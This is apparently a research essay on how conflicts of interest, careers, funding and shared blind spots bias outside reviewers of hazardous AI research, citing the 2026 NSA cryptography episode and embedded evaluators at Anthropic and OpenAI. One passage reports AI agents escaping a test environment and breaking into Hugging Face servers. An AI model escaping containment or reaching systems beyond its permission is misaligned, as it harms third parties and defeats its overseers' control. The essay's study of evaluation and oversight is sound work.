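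Scientists greatly overestimate the risk and harm of being beaten to publication. The 822 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected to lose 59% of citations if it happened, and put the chance of it happening at 27%, when the actual figure was about 3%. A reviewer deciding whether to delay a competitor will act on the loss they expect. When a well-known lab beat an obscure one, it took 65% of the citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one took only 46%. A famous lab reviewing a small team's work therefore has more than usual to gain from publishing first.

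AI companies compete more for customers and investment than for citations, and nobody has measured what a few weeks' lead is worth to them in the same way. But one finding from biology probably carries over. Kellogg Insight (2025), describing related work by Hill and Stein, reports that teams in the most competitive races uploaded their structures two months faster and did significantly worse work. Some of the *Annals* reviewers also admitted submitting their own papers sooner after reading a competitor's. If a result is hazardous, reviewing it could therefore lead a second, less careful team to publish it, which the review was meant to prevent.

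### What experiments show about judging competitors

It is hard to prove that a harsh review was strategic, because the work may just have been bad. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, avoided this problem by using a laboratory game. As Balietti explains in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, 144 people played a simplified version of scientific publishing, making pictures, submitting them to exhibitions and reviewing each other's. Competition led to more varied and innovative pictures, but also to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. The players marked down their rivals and rejected more work, but the accepted pictures were no better, according to Times Higher Education's *Peer review system 'leads to good research going unpublished'*.

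In that game every player could gain by giving everyone else the lowest score. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, studied a setting where reviewers must rank their competitors, so they can't mark everyone down. They had 55 students on a graduate AI course play a game with 20 positions. Each student had a number from 1 to 20 representing the quality of their work, saw the numbers of four competitors and ranked those four. The game combined everyone's rankings into a final order. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings to finish as high as possible. The students played four rounds against computer players that ranked honestly, and a fifth against each other.

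In the first round, half of the students whose strategy was clear reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth, 96% had found a better method, which was to put the competitors closest to their own level at the bottom and those who posed no threat at the top. The students were following instructions, so the results don't measure how often people cheat, but they do show how quickly people learn to do it well. They also show that a clever cheat is harsh only towards direct rivals and so looks fair to everyone else.

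Stelmakh and colleagues also built a statistical test for such manipulation. In the first four rounds, it caught the cheating between 57% and 100% of the time when it had a set of honest rankings for comparison. Without those rankings, it caught the cheating at most 17% of the time. It did badly in the fifth round either way, which the researchers attributed to an unlucky assignment of players. A lab checking whether a competitor's advice is slanted is in a worse position, because it has only a handful of verdicts to examine and no correct answers to compare them with. It can't count on catching a biased reviewer afterwards, so it has to reduce the incentive beforehand.

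### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Competing labs can still examine each other's work in some circumstances. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published what they found. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies temporarily relaxed some of their models' external safeguards so that the testers could see more of how the models themselves behaved. They published the results even though, as SQ Magazine notes, Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service.

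In the exercise, two commercial rivals agreed on terms, criticised each other in public and remained on speaking terms, which is good evidence that rivals can test each other's products. It is weak evidence that they could safely read each other's unpublished research, because the tests didn't require either company to show the other an unpublished method or an unreleased model. All of the models were already on sale, so any competitor could pay to study their answers, and neither company could stop a release by finding a fault.

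Because the arrangement was mutual, each company knew that the other would be reporting on it, which may encourage fairness or leniency. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* describes a game in which members of six research laboratories at Johns Hopkins University spent 40 minutes solving problems and reviewing each other's solutions. In the open version, each solution a player accepted raised the chance that others would accept the player's next one by about 2%. In the closed version, it made no significant difference. The effect in the open version was small and only just statistically significant, and the players were colleagues playing a game. Still, two labs that regularly review each other's papers could gradually start trading approvals, the opposite of what the table above predicts for a single review.

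### Governments have something to gain too

A government looks like a natural alternative to a competitor, since it doesn't sell chatbots and can keep secrets. The largest test of this so far began in the summer of 2026. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA protects sensitive US government systems and also breaks other countries' codes. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could, given enough computing power.

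On 2 December the NSA made part of this public, announcing that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

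The NSA's position resembles lab B's. The agency's code-breaking side gains when a result stays secret, because knowing about a weakness that others don't may let it read messages that they can't. The NSA also uses the companies' products. In April, Reuters' *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) relayed a report, which Reuters could not verify, that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. In August, Defense One (2026) described the agency as pushing to adopt AI faster.

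But the NSA also has to defend American systems, and for that it needs people to replace weak encryption. The December warning served that purpose, and VandeHei reports that it came sooner than even the companies expected. An agency that cared only about breaking codes would have kept quiet. Outsiders can't tell how the NSA weighed the two aims when it advised on the details. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the government nor the companies have named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Withholding this information protects everyone who still relies on those standards, but it would also suit an agency that wanted to exploit the flaws.

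The government also reportedly went beyond advising on disclosure. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times article, based on unnamed sources, which says the NSA asked the two labs to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the labs complied, and adds that officials feared China could steal the work. On 8 December, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency was disputing these accounts. In their joint statement, the labs don't mention a request or announce a pause, and they defend continued testing on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

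The labs cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she welcomes coordination with security agencies over discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to repair them. But she distinguishes caution in disclosing a discovery from slowing down discovery. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attack and review, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The article discloses that Goldwasser also has a stake, as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

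Her distinction is useful to any lab that consults a government. When a lab asks whether to publish a paper, a reviewer with power over the lab may instead answer whether the research should continue or who should be included. Goldwasser's point about containment is less convincing. Other groups may well find the same weaknesses eventually, but a year's delay could still be valuable if people use it to replace their encryption. Her point is a better argument against stopping the research than against keeping the methods secret for a while.

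The episode also showed how much people can give away about a secret without revealing its details. Eight technology companies signed a joint call for faster upgrades on the day of the NSA's warning. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, one of the signatories, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" he couldn't yet describe. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that Prince also advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk. These methods protect most web traffic and online banking. Prince may have been trying to get people to act, but he also told would-be attackers which methods might be vulnerable.

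Johnson describes the result as an information vacuum, which people online filled with increasingly dire speculation. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. A US official said that people didn't have to hoard food. Anyone who knew the truth that week could have made a good deal of money from it. No report suggests that a reviewer did, but reviewers can profit from trading on a secret even if they don't compete in research.

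### What might protect the author

The obvious remedies try to stop the reviewer from using the result. If they work perfectly, they move a competitor from the first row of the table to the second, because a lab that can't use a secret result would like it to become public. So an author who prevents misuse should expect the reviewer to lean towards publication, and a mistaken publication can't be undone.

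**Confidentiality agreements** are cheap and probably work best against the most common lapse in the *Annals* survey, showing a manuscript to a colleague. An agreement can name everyone who may see the document and require them to sign. But people who sign can still remember and use an idea, and the Immunex dispute suggests that enforcing an agreement against a company that denies using what it saw would be slow and uncertain. Any compensation would also go to the author, although a leak of hazardous information would mostly harm other people.

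Giving reviewers a summary instead of the method leaves a competitor less to use, but in an idea hazard the valuable part is the fact that something works. It also makes the review worse, because a reviewer can't judge whether a method will work on large models without knowing what it is. A team could get some of the benefit of a review by asking a narrower question, such as "Would a 20% saving in training cost matter to you?" This reveals little, especially if the team asks about several possible savings and only one is real. If the reviewer says no, the team doesn't need to show the method to anyone outside.

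A competing lab could assign the review to a few employees who have no contact with the teams that train its models, much as law firms separate lawyers whose clients are in dispute. This should reduce misuse, as long as the separation lasts after the review and the reviewers don't soon join a training team. But the lab still pays them, and they will gradually lose the knowledge of current training work that was the reason for asking a competitor.

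**Waiting periods.** A reviewer could promise not to publish or work on the paper's topic for, say, six months. An individual academic could realistically keep this promise, and it would remove much of the advantage of delaying a competitor's paper. A large AI company is unlikely to stop a line of research because one employee read a document, and an outsider couldn't check whether it had. The promise would also have to hold even if someone else published the result, because otherwise a reviewer eager to resume work would have a reason to hope for a leak.

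**Retired experts** have no team to pass ideas to and no product to protect, so using them is the only one of the five remedies that addresses both misuse and slant. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly. A researcher who left a large lab two years ago can judge whether a method is sound but may not know whether the lab now uses it. Former employees may also still own shares in the company, which can be worth more than a salary, so an author should ask about shares before sending anything.

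For most results, a recently retired researcher without shares seems a better first reviewer than a current competitor. If the decision then depends on whether the large labs already know something, the author can ask a competitor that one question. I don't expect any of these measures to make it safe to show a competitor a complete and valuable training method.

### The antitrust risk

American antitrust law is another reason for labs to be careful about asking competitors to review their work. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If two labs agree not to release a cheaper way of training models, their customers could argue that they conspired to keep prices up. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on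 competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public.

This worry is no longer only theoretical. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

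The suit concerns public statements about the pace of AI, not reviews of particular papers, and its claims are only allegations. But private messages in which one lab advises another to withhold a useful result would probably give a plaintiff stronger evidence than public speeches do. The legal risk should be smallest when the advice goes only one way, covers a single result and leaves the author to decide alone. It rises if the reviewer promises to hold back similar work in return, or if the labs also discuss prices or release dates. Passing everything through a nonprofit may not help, because competitors can also reach an agreement through a go-between.

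A veto rule, which lets a single reviewer stop publication, looks especially unwise when the reviewer is a competitor. It would let one company decide what another may release, and give the most power to a reviewer who had read the full method and wanted to keep it private.

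## How do careers and funding affect what reviewers say?

Careers and funding can influence university researchers and evaluation nonprofits, even though they seem like safer reviewers than a rival lab because they have no competing model to improve. Evaluators need labs to keep giving them access, nonprofits need donors, and a young researcher may hope to work at the lab that wrote the paper. Almost everyone wants colleagues to respect their judgement. These pressures can sway even an honest reviewer, because many publication decisions are close enough that a reviewer could reasonably support either side.

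### Staying on good terms with the lab

A lab that picks its own reviewers can decide not to pick them again. A reviewer who knows this may drop a marginal objection or soften the wording of a serious one. Even if no reviewer does this, the lab can end up with lenient reviewers because it stops inviting the strict ones.

METR, the evaluator that reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss method, has been unusually open about this pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. In the report, METR acknowledges that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and its later judgement calls. Any company could have dropped out silently before approving the release of its information. METR set a fairly high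 bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report itself.

METR made concessions because it needed the companies to take part, not because they paid it. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR states that it accepts no compensation for such work, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An unpaid publication reviewer who wants to see the next paper may feel the same pressure.

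This pressure pushes reviewers towards whatever the lab wants to hear, which may be "publish" or "don't publish". A lab about to launch a product would like an outsider to call the product safe. A lab that has found a cheaper way to train models may prefer to hear that the method is too dangerous to share, since that gives it a respectable reason to keep a trade secret. Donors can also influence reviewers. Many people who fund AI safety nonprofits do so because they worry about AI, so a reviewer hoping for a grant from them has some reason not to look careless about speeding up AI development.

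### Saying what an expert is expected to say

Even a reviewer who needs nothing from the lab may not give honest advice if they want to be thought well informed. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analysed an expert who cares only about this reputation, and whose listeners judge the expert by comparing the advice with what later happens. They found that such an expert typically does not want to report honestly.

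Suppose everyone in a field believes that one paper in ten would be harmful to publish. This is their shared prior, the probability of harm they assign before looking at a particular paper. Half of the reviewers are good and judge a paper correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are right 50% of the time. Nobody knows which reviewers are good, including the reviewers themselves, so a typical reviewer expects to be right 70% of the time.

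Now a reviewer reads a paper that looks harmful. Since harmful papers are rare, the chance that this one is harmful rises only from 10% to 21%:

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21

If listeners assume the reviewer is being honest, a verdict that turns out right raises their confidence that the reviewer is good from 50% to 64%, and one that turns out wrong lowers it to 17%. A reviewer who sees a 21% chance of serious harm can therefore expect listeners' confidence to be about 26% after calling the paper harmful and 54% after calling it safe. So the reviewer calls it safe, and the author never learns that the risk has doubled to a level that would be a good reason to wait.

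A reviewer who thought the paper looked safe would also call it safe, so the author learns nothing from the verdict. With these numbers, honesty is in the reviewer's interest only if the shared prior probability of harm is between 30% and 70%. In a field where people expect 80% of papers to do harm, the same reviewer would call every paper harmful.

The example optimistically assumes that the truth comes out. Nobody may ever learn whether a paper accelerated AI. In that case, events can't prove a dissenter right, and listeners can judge a reviewer only by how plausible the verdict sounds to them. A verdict of "safe" would leave the reviewer at 62%, and "harmful" at 26%.

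Asking for a finer answer than yes or no may not help much. In *Professional Advice* (1999), an earlier version of the theory, Ottaviani and Sørensen let the expert choose from an unlimited range of messages and found that at most two carried information. The expert could credibly convey which way the evidence pointed but not how strongly. A team that asks reviewers to score a paper's danger from 0 to 100 could therefore learn little more than it would from yes-or-no answers, although its decision depends on how large the danger is.

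People seem to be somewhat more honest than this theory predicts. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested it in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. As predicted, the participants giving advice were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when their listeners expected honesty. But many told the truth even when it wasn't in their interest. Reviewers who care about preventing harm would presumably be at least as honest, though they also have more at stake than the participants did.

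### Blame for the visible mistake

If a reviewer approves a paper and somebody uses it to make a weapon, people will ask who approved it. If the reviewer blocks a useful paper, few people notice the lost benefits. Drug regulators face a similar problem, since it is easy to name patients injured by an approved drug but hard to name those who died waiting for a good drug to be approved.

Suppose a reviewer expects 50 times as much blame for approving a harmful paper as for blocking a harmless one. To minimise expected blame, the reviewer should approve a paper only if its chance of doing harm is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. That limit is right only if the blame is in proportion to the damage, meaning that publishing a harmful paper really is 50 times worse than blocking a harmless one.

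Reviewers may well be blamed more for blocking a paper that speeds up AI capabilities than for approving it. In the argument over whether RLHF sped up AI, no one suggested blaming whoever had approved the papers. A reviewer who approves a paper that brings dangerous AI forward by a week will probably never hear about it, but a researcher whose paper is blocked will know immediately, and may sit on the reviewer's next hiring committee. Fear of blame should therefore make reviewers too strict about results that lead to identifiable misuse, and too lenient about results that speed up the whole field. This is only an argument from incentives, since no one has measured either effect among AI reviewers.

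One person can feel all of these pressures at once. An evaluator reviewing a new open-weight model may want the lab to invite them back and may work in a field that expects most releases to be harmless, both of which favour approval. The same evaluator may also fear having approved a model that is later used in an attack, which favours rejection. An author who knows only that a reviewer has "career incentives" can't tell which way to correct the verdict, so it is more useful to ask who could punish the reviewer and for which answer.

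### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on paying reviewers differently comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants. They randomly moved about half of the plants to the new system for two years and kept the rest on the old one.

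The new system assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose them. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant couldn't reward a favorable report or punish an unfavorable one. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks.

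Under the old system, according to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Reported readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors were picking acceptable numbers rather than measuring.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

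This is unusually strong evidence that a reviewer's dependence on the client can ruin a review, and that changing the reviewer's terms can largely fix the problem. But the trial introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### What publication review could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. AI labs could pay into a common fund that gives reviewers a fixed fee whatever they advise. But if the fund's managers had strong views about AI risk, reviewers might try to please them instead of the labs. Central payment also wouldn't remove the need for access, which METR depends on.

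Labs could also assign reviewers at random, but only from a list of people who understand the topic and can keep a secret. Gujarat had plenty of qualified auditors, but for a new result about the internal workings of language models, there might be only ten suitable outsiders, and half of them may hope to work at one of the same three labs. Random assignment stops a lab from choosing the most agreeable person on the list, but it wouldn't remove a pressure that everyone on the list feels.

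The re-checks are much harder to reproduce for publication decisions. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, but nobody can measure whether a paper should have been published. Nobody can observe whether a paper the team held back would have caused the predicted harm, or how AI would have developed without a paper the team published.

A second reviewer could repeat the first one's work, but two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Paying reviewers for agreement would make this problem worse by adding to the conformity that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, because each would earn more by guessing what the other would say.

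Some parts of a review can still be checked. A second engineer can test whether a claimed 20% saving in computing power is real. If a reviewer predicts that another group will publish the same result within six months, anyone can check after six months whether it did. A fund could ask for several such predictions in every review and pay reviewers for accuracy on those alone. This would reward careful reviewers, although someone who is good at forecasting publications may be no better than others at judging harm.

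Another reason to expect less from these reforms than from Gujarat's is that a reviewer's biases can point in different directions. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were known to lean one way, because the plants wanted low numbers, and cutting the tie between plant and auditor removed that bias. A reviewer who no longer depends on a lab may still follow the consensus or fear being blamed for an attack. If the lab's influence had been offsetting that fear, removing the influence could make the reviewer more cautious but no more accurate.

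### Who controls the embedded evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators assess models and safety practices but don't decide whether to publish research papers. The terms are still worth studying because the labs and evaluators negotiated them partly to protect the evaluators' independence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company thinks independence requires, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have Anthropic equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published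 on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote the advice on publishing interpretability research. Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates how models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

METR avoids the most obvious problem by refusing payment, but Anthropic's second arrangement brings it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the consulting firm Accenture will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is hard to see how Accenture meets Anthropic's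 own standard of independence. To its credit, Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pool or from governments, though neither source exists yet. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them, but it can't veto METR's findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information from its assessors' reports.

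Anthropic's power to redact had its first big test within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers this, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss.

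Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redaction was therefore the kind of publication decision an outside reviewer might advise on, but here the lab removed material the reviewer wanted to include. When a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the information was both highly commercially sensitive and able to accelerate other developers. White declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Both reasons may be true, but outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered, as with Google DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers. The redactions also prevent a re-check like the one in Gujarat, unless Anthropic gives a second evaluator access.

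OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings, but a long argument about redactions could also delay a METR report. For a publication decision, delay can do as much damage as a veto, because advice that arrives after the release can't help anyone decide whether to release.

The labs also control how long the evaluators stay. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. OpenAI doesn't need to revoke anything, because its pilots with outside evaluators are temporary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month one. An assessor who wants a second pilot therefore depends on OpenAI being satisfied with the first.

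Neither lab has copied random assignment. OpenAI seems to have chosen well, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the four it chose as credible partners. But Mowshowitz also points out that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September. Safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

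Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and that seems especially valuable. By 4 December, less than three weeks into the programme, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Saying this about a host in the first month of a four-month stay takes some independence. A publication reviewer could ask for the same right and use it to state what they saw and how long they had, without revealing anything hazardous.

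### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also rely on insiders, who know which experiment failed and which document to ask for. These insiders depend on the lab for all their income, and a dispute at OpenAI showed what they might risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

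The two sides disagree about why the researchers were fired. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

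The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Their open letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

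Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI may have a good reason not to publish that information, since doing so would repeat the alleged breach. A lab also needs to enforce confidentiality. If employees could pass anything they liked to an evaluator, the lab would probably let fewer evaluators in.

But the effect on candour doesn't depend much on whose account is correct. An employee who reads both will learn that three people lost their jobs after dealings with outsiders, but not what they did wrong. The safest response is to answer an evaluator's questions through official channels and volunteer nothing. The evaluator would still receive every document it requested, but nobody would mention the one it hadn't known to request, and the final report wouldn't show that anything was missing.

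Only the dismissed researchers have said that this happened, and they have an obvious interest in the matter. OpenAI and METR still had at least a formal relationship six weeks later, when METR was announced as one of four assessors. OpenAI's terms for those assessors also cover their discussions with employees. A lab that wants honest publication reviews could go further by telling its staff in writing, before a review starts, which topics they may discuss with the reviewer, and by promising not to punish anyone who keeps to those topics.

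### The case for dependent reviewers

Many evaluators would reply that a reviewer with no ties to a lab usually doesn't know what happens inside it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, because they arose much earlier in development. On this view, meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee, which only the lab can grant. Most people who know enough to use that access will also have friends or former colleagues at the lab. Gyges notes that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

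This reply is convincing about access, but it doesn't justify every kind of dependence. A lab can give a reviewer full access without also choosing the reviewer, paying the fee and deciding whether to invite them back. In banking, the precedent Anthropic itself cites, examiners work inside the banks they supervise, but the banks can't dismiss them because their authority comes from the government.

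Defenders of the current arrangements can also argue that reviewers have a public record to protect. An evaluator that keeps approving things that later go wrong will lose the trust that makes its approval valuable, so even a reviewer who wants repeat business has a reason to be honest. METR's openness about its own concessions fits this argument, since an organisation that cared only about pleasing labs would not have published them.

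A public record disciplines reviewers only to the extent that readers can compare it with what happened. Redactions make that harder, and for publication decisions there may be no outcome to compare it with. A public record can even increase the pressure to conform, because named experts may agree with everyone else to protect their reputations, which anonymous experts don't need to do. As a compromise, the lab could keep individual verdicts confidential at first and publish them with their reasons after a few years, when most of the results will no longer be hazardous. In the meantime, it could publish how many papers it sent out, how often the reviewers objected and how often it overruled them. These numbers would not reveal any dangerous ideas, and a lab whose reviewers had never objected would need to explain why.

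## Do reviewers from the author's own community share the author's blind spots?

A reviewer with no stake in a result, no wish to please the lab and no fear of blame can still make the same mistake as the author. People who trained under the same supervisors and read the same forums tend to worry about the same dangers and have the same blind spots. Their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same cases, so adding more such reviewers doesn't cancel the mistakes.

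Reviewers from the author's own community don't necessarily share the author's blind spots. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the four people Conjecture hoped to consult, have argued in public for years about whether powerful AI will arrive suddenly or gradually. But all four wrote for the same forum and took the dangers of advanced AI very seriously. An economist or a chip designer might have asked questions that none of them would.

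### How much another opinion is worth

Suppose n reviewers each estimate how many weeks of acceleration a paper would cause, and all are equally accurate. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the variance of the error (its average squared size, leaving aside any bias they share) by n. Now suppose the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging then reduces the variance only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of what it was for one reviewer, so the group is worth

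n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. Five reviewers with r = 0.5 are worth 1.7. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no number of reviewers is worth more than two.

If five independent reviewers vote and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. A majority of 101 such reviewers is almost always right. But suppose the reviewers share a blind spot that makes all of them wrong in 20% of cases. To be right 70% of the time overall, each must be right in 87.5% of the remaining cases. A majority of five is then right 79% of the time, and no pool, however large, can do better than 80%.

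The blind spot makes unanimous verdicts, which a team is most likely to trust, much less reliable than the drop from 84% to 79% suggests. When five independent reviewers all agree, they are wrong about 1% of the time, compared with a third of the time when they share the blind spot.

Averaging reviewers' guesses doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose a paper would speed up AI by six weeks, but reviewers in its field tend to guess two, with individual guesses typically three weeks above or below that. The average of nine independent guesses would typically fall within about a week of two, and asking more people would only make the team more confident in the wrong number. If the reviewers underestimated every paper by the same four weeks, r wouldn't reveal it, because a correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together. Reviewers can therefore appear independent even when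 they share a large bias.

### What studies of close reviewers have found

Nobody has measured how often AI safety researchers make the same mistakes about publication. The closest evidence comes from grant panels and journals, where reviewers judge the quality of work rather than its danger.

At the US National Institutes of Health, panels of scientists score grant applications. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that these scientists were more biased about projects in their own area but also better at telling good ones from bad. The bias was modest, with the chance of winning a grant rising by 2.2% for each additional permanent panel member who had cited the applicant's work. The benefit of the scientists' expertise at least made up for this bias, so a funder that replaced them with impartial reviewers might choose worse projects.

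Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, looked for favouritism at *PLOS ONE*, where it ought to be weak. The online journal asks reviewers only whether a study is scientifically valid, and it has almost unlimited space, so authors hardly compete with each other. For 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts, the researchers measured how closely each reviewer was linked to the authors through joint papers. A past co-author was one step away, and a co-author's co-author was two. With each step closer, reviewers gave about 0.11 points more on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept).

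Reviewers two steps away from the author in the co-authorship network were more generous than distant ones, although they had little to gain from doing the author a favour. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that scientists cluster in "schools of thought" whose members share assumptions about how to do research. If that is right, excluding an author's friends and co-authors won't remove the bias. In a field as small as AI safety, also excluding co-authors of co-authors might leave nobody to ask.

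The study can't show whether the close reviewers were too kind or the distant ones too harsh. But reviewers of the same manuscript barely agreed, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and people who disagree that much can't share most of their errors. If r were 0.19, five reviewers would be as informative as almost three independent ones. *PLOS ONE* drew its reviewers from the whole of neuroscience, though, so r would probably be higher for a lab that asks five people from one school.

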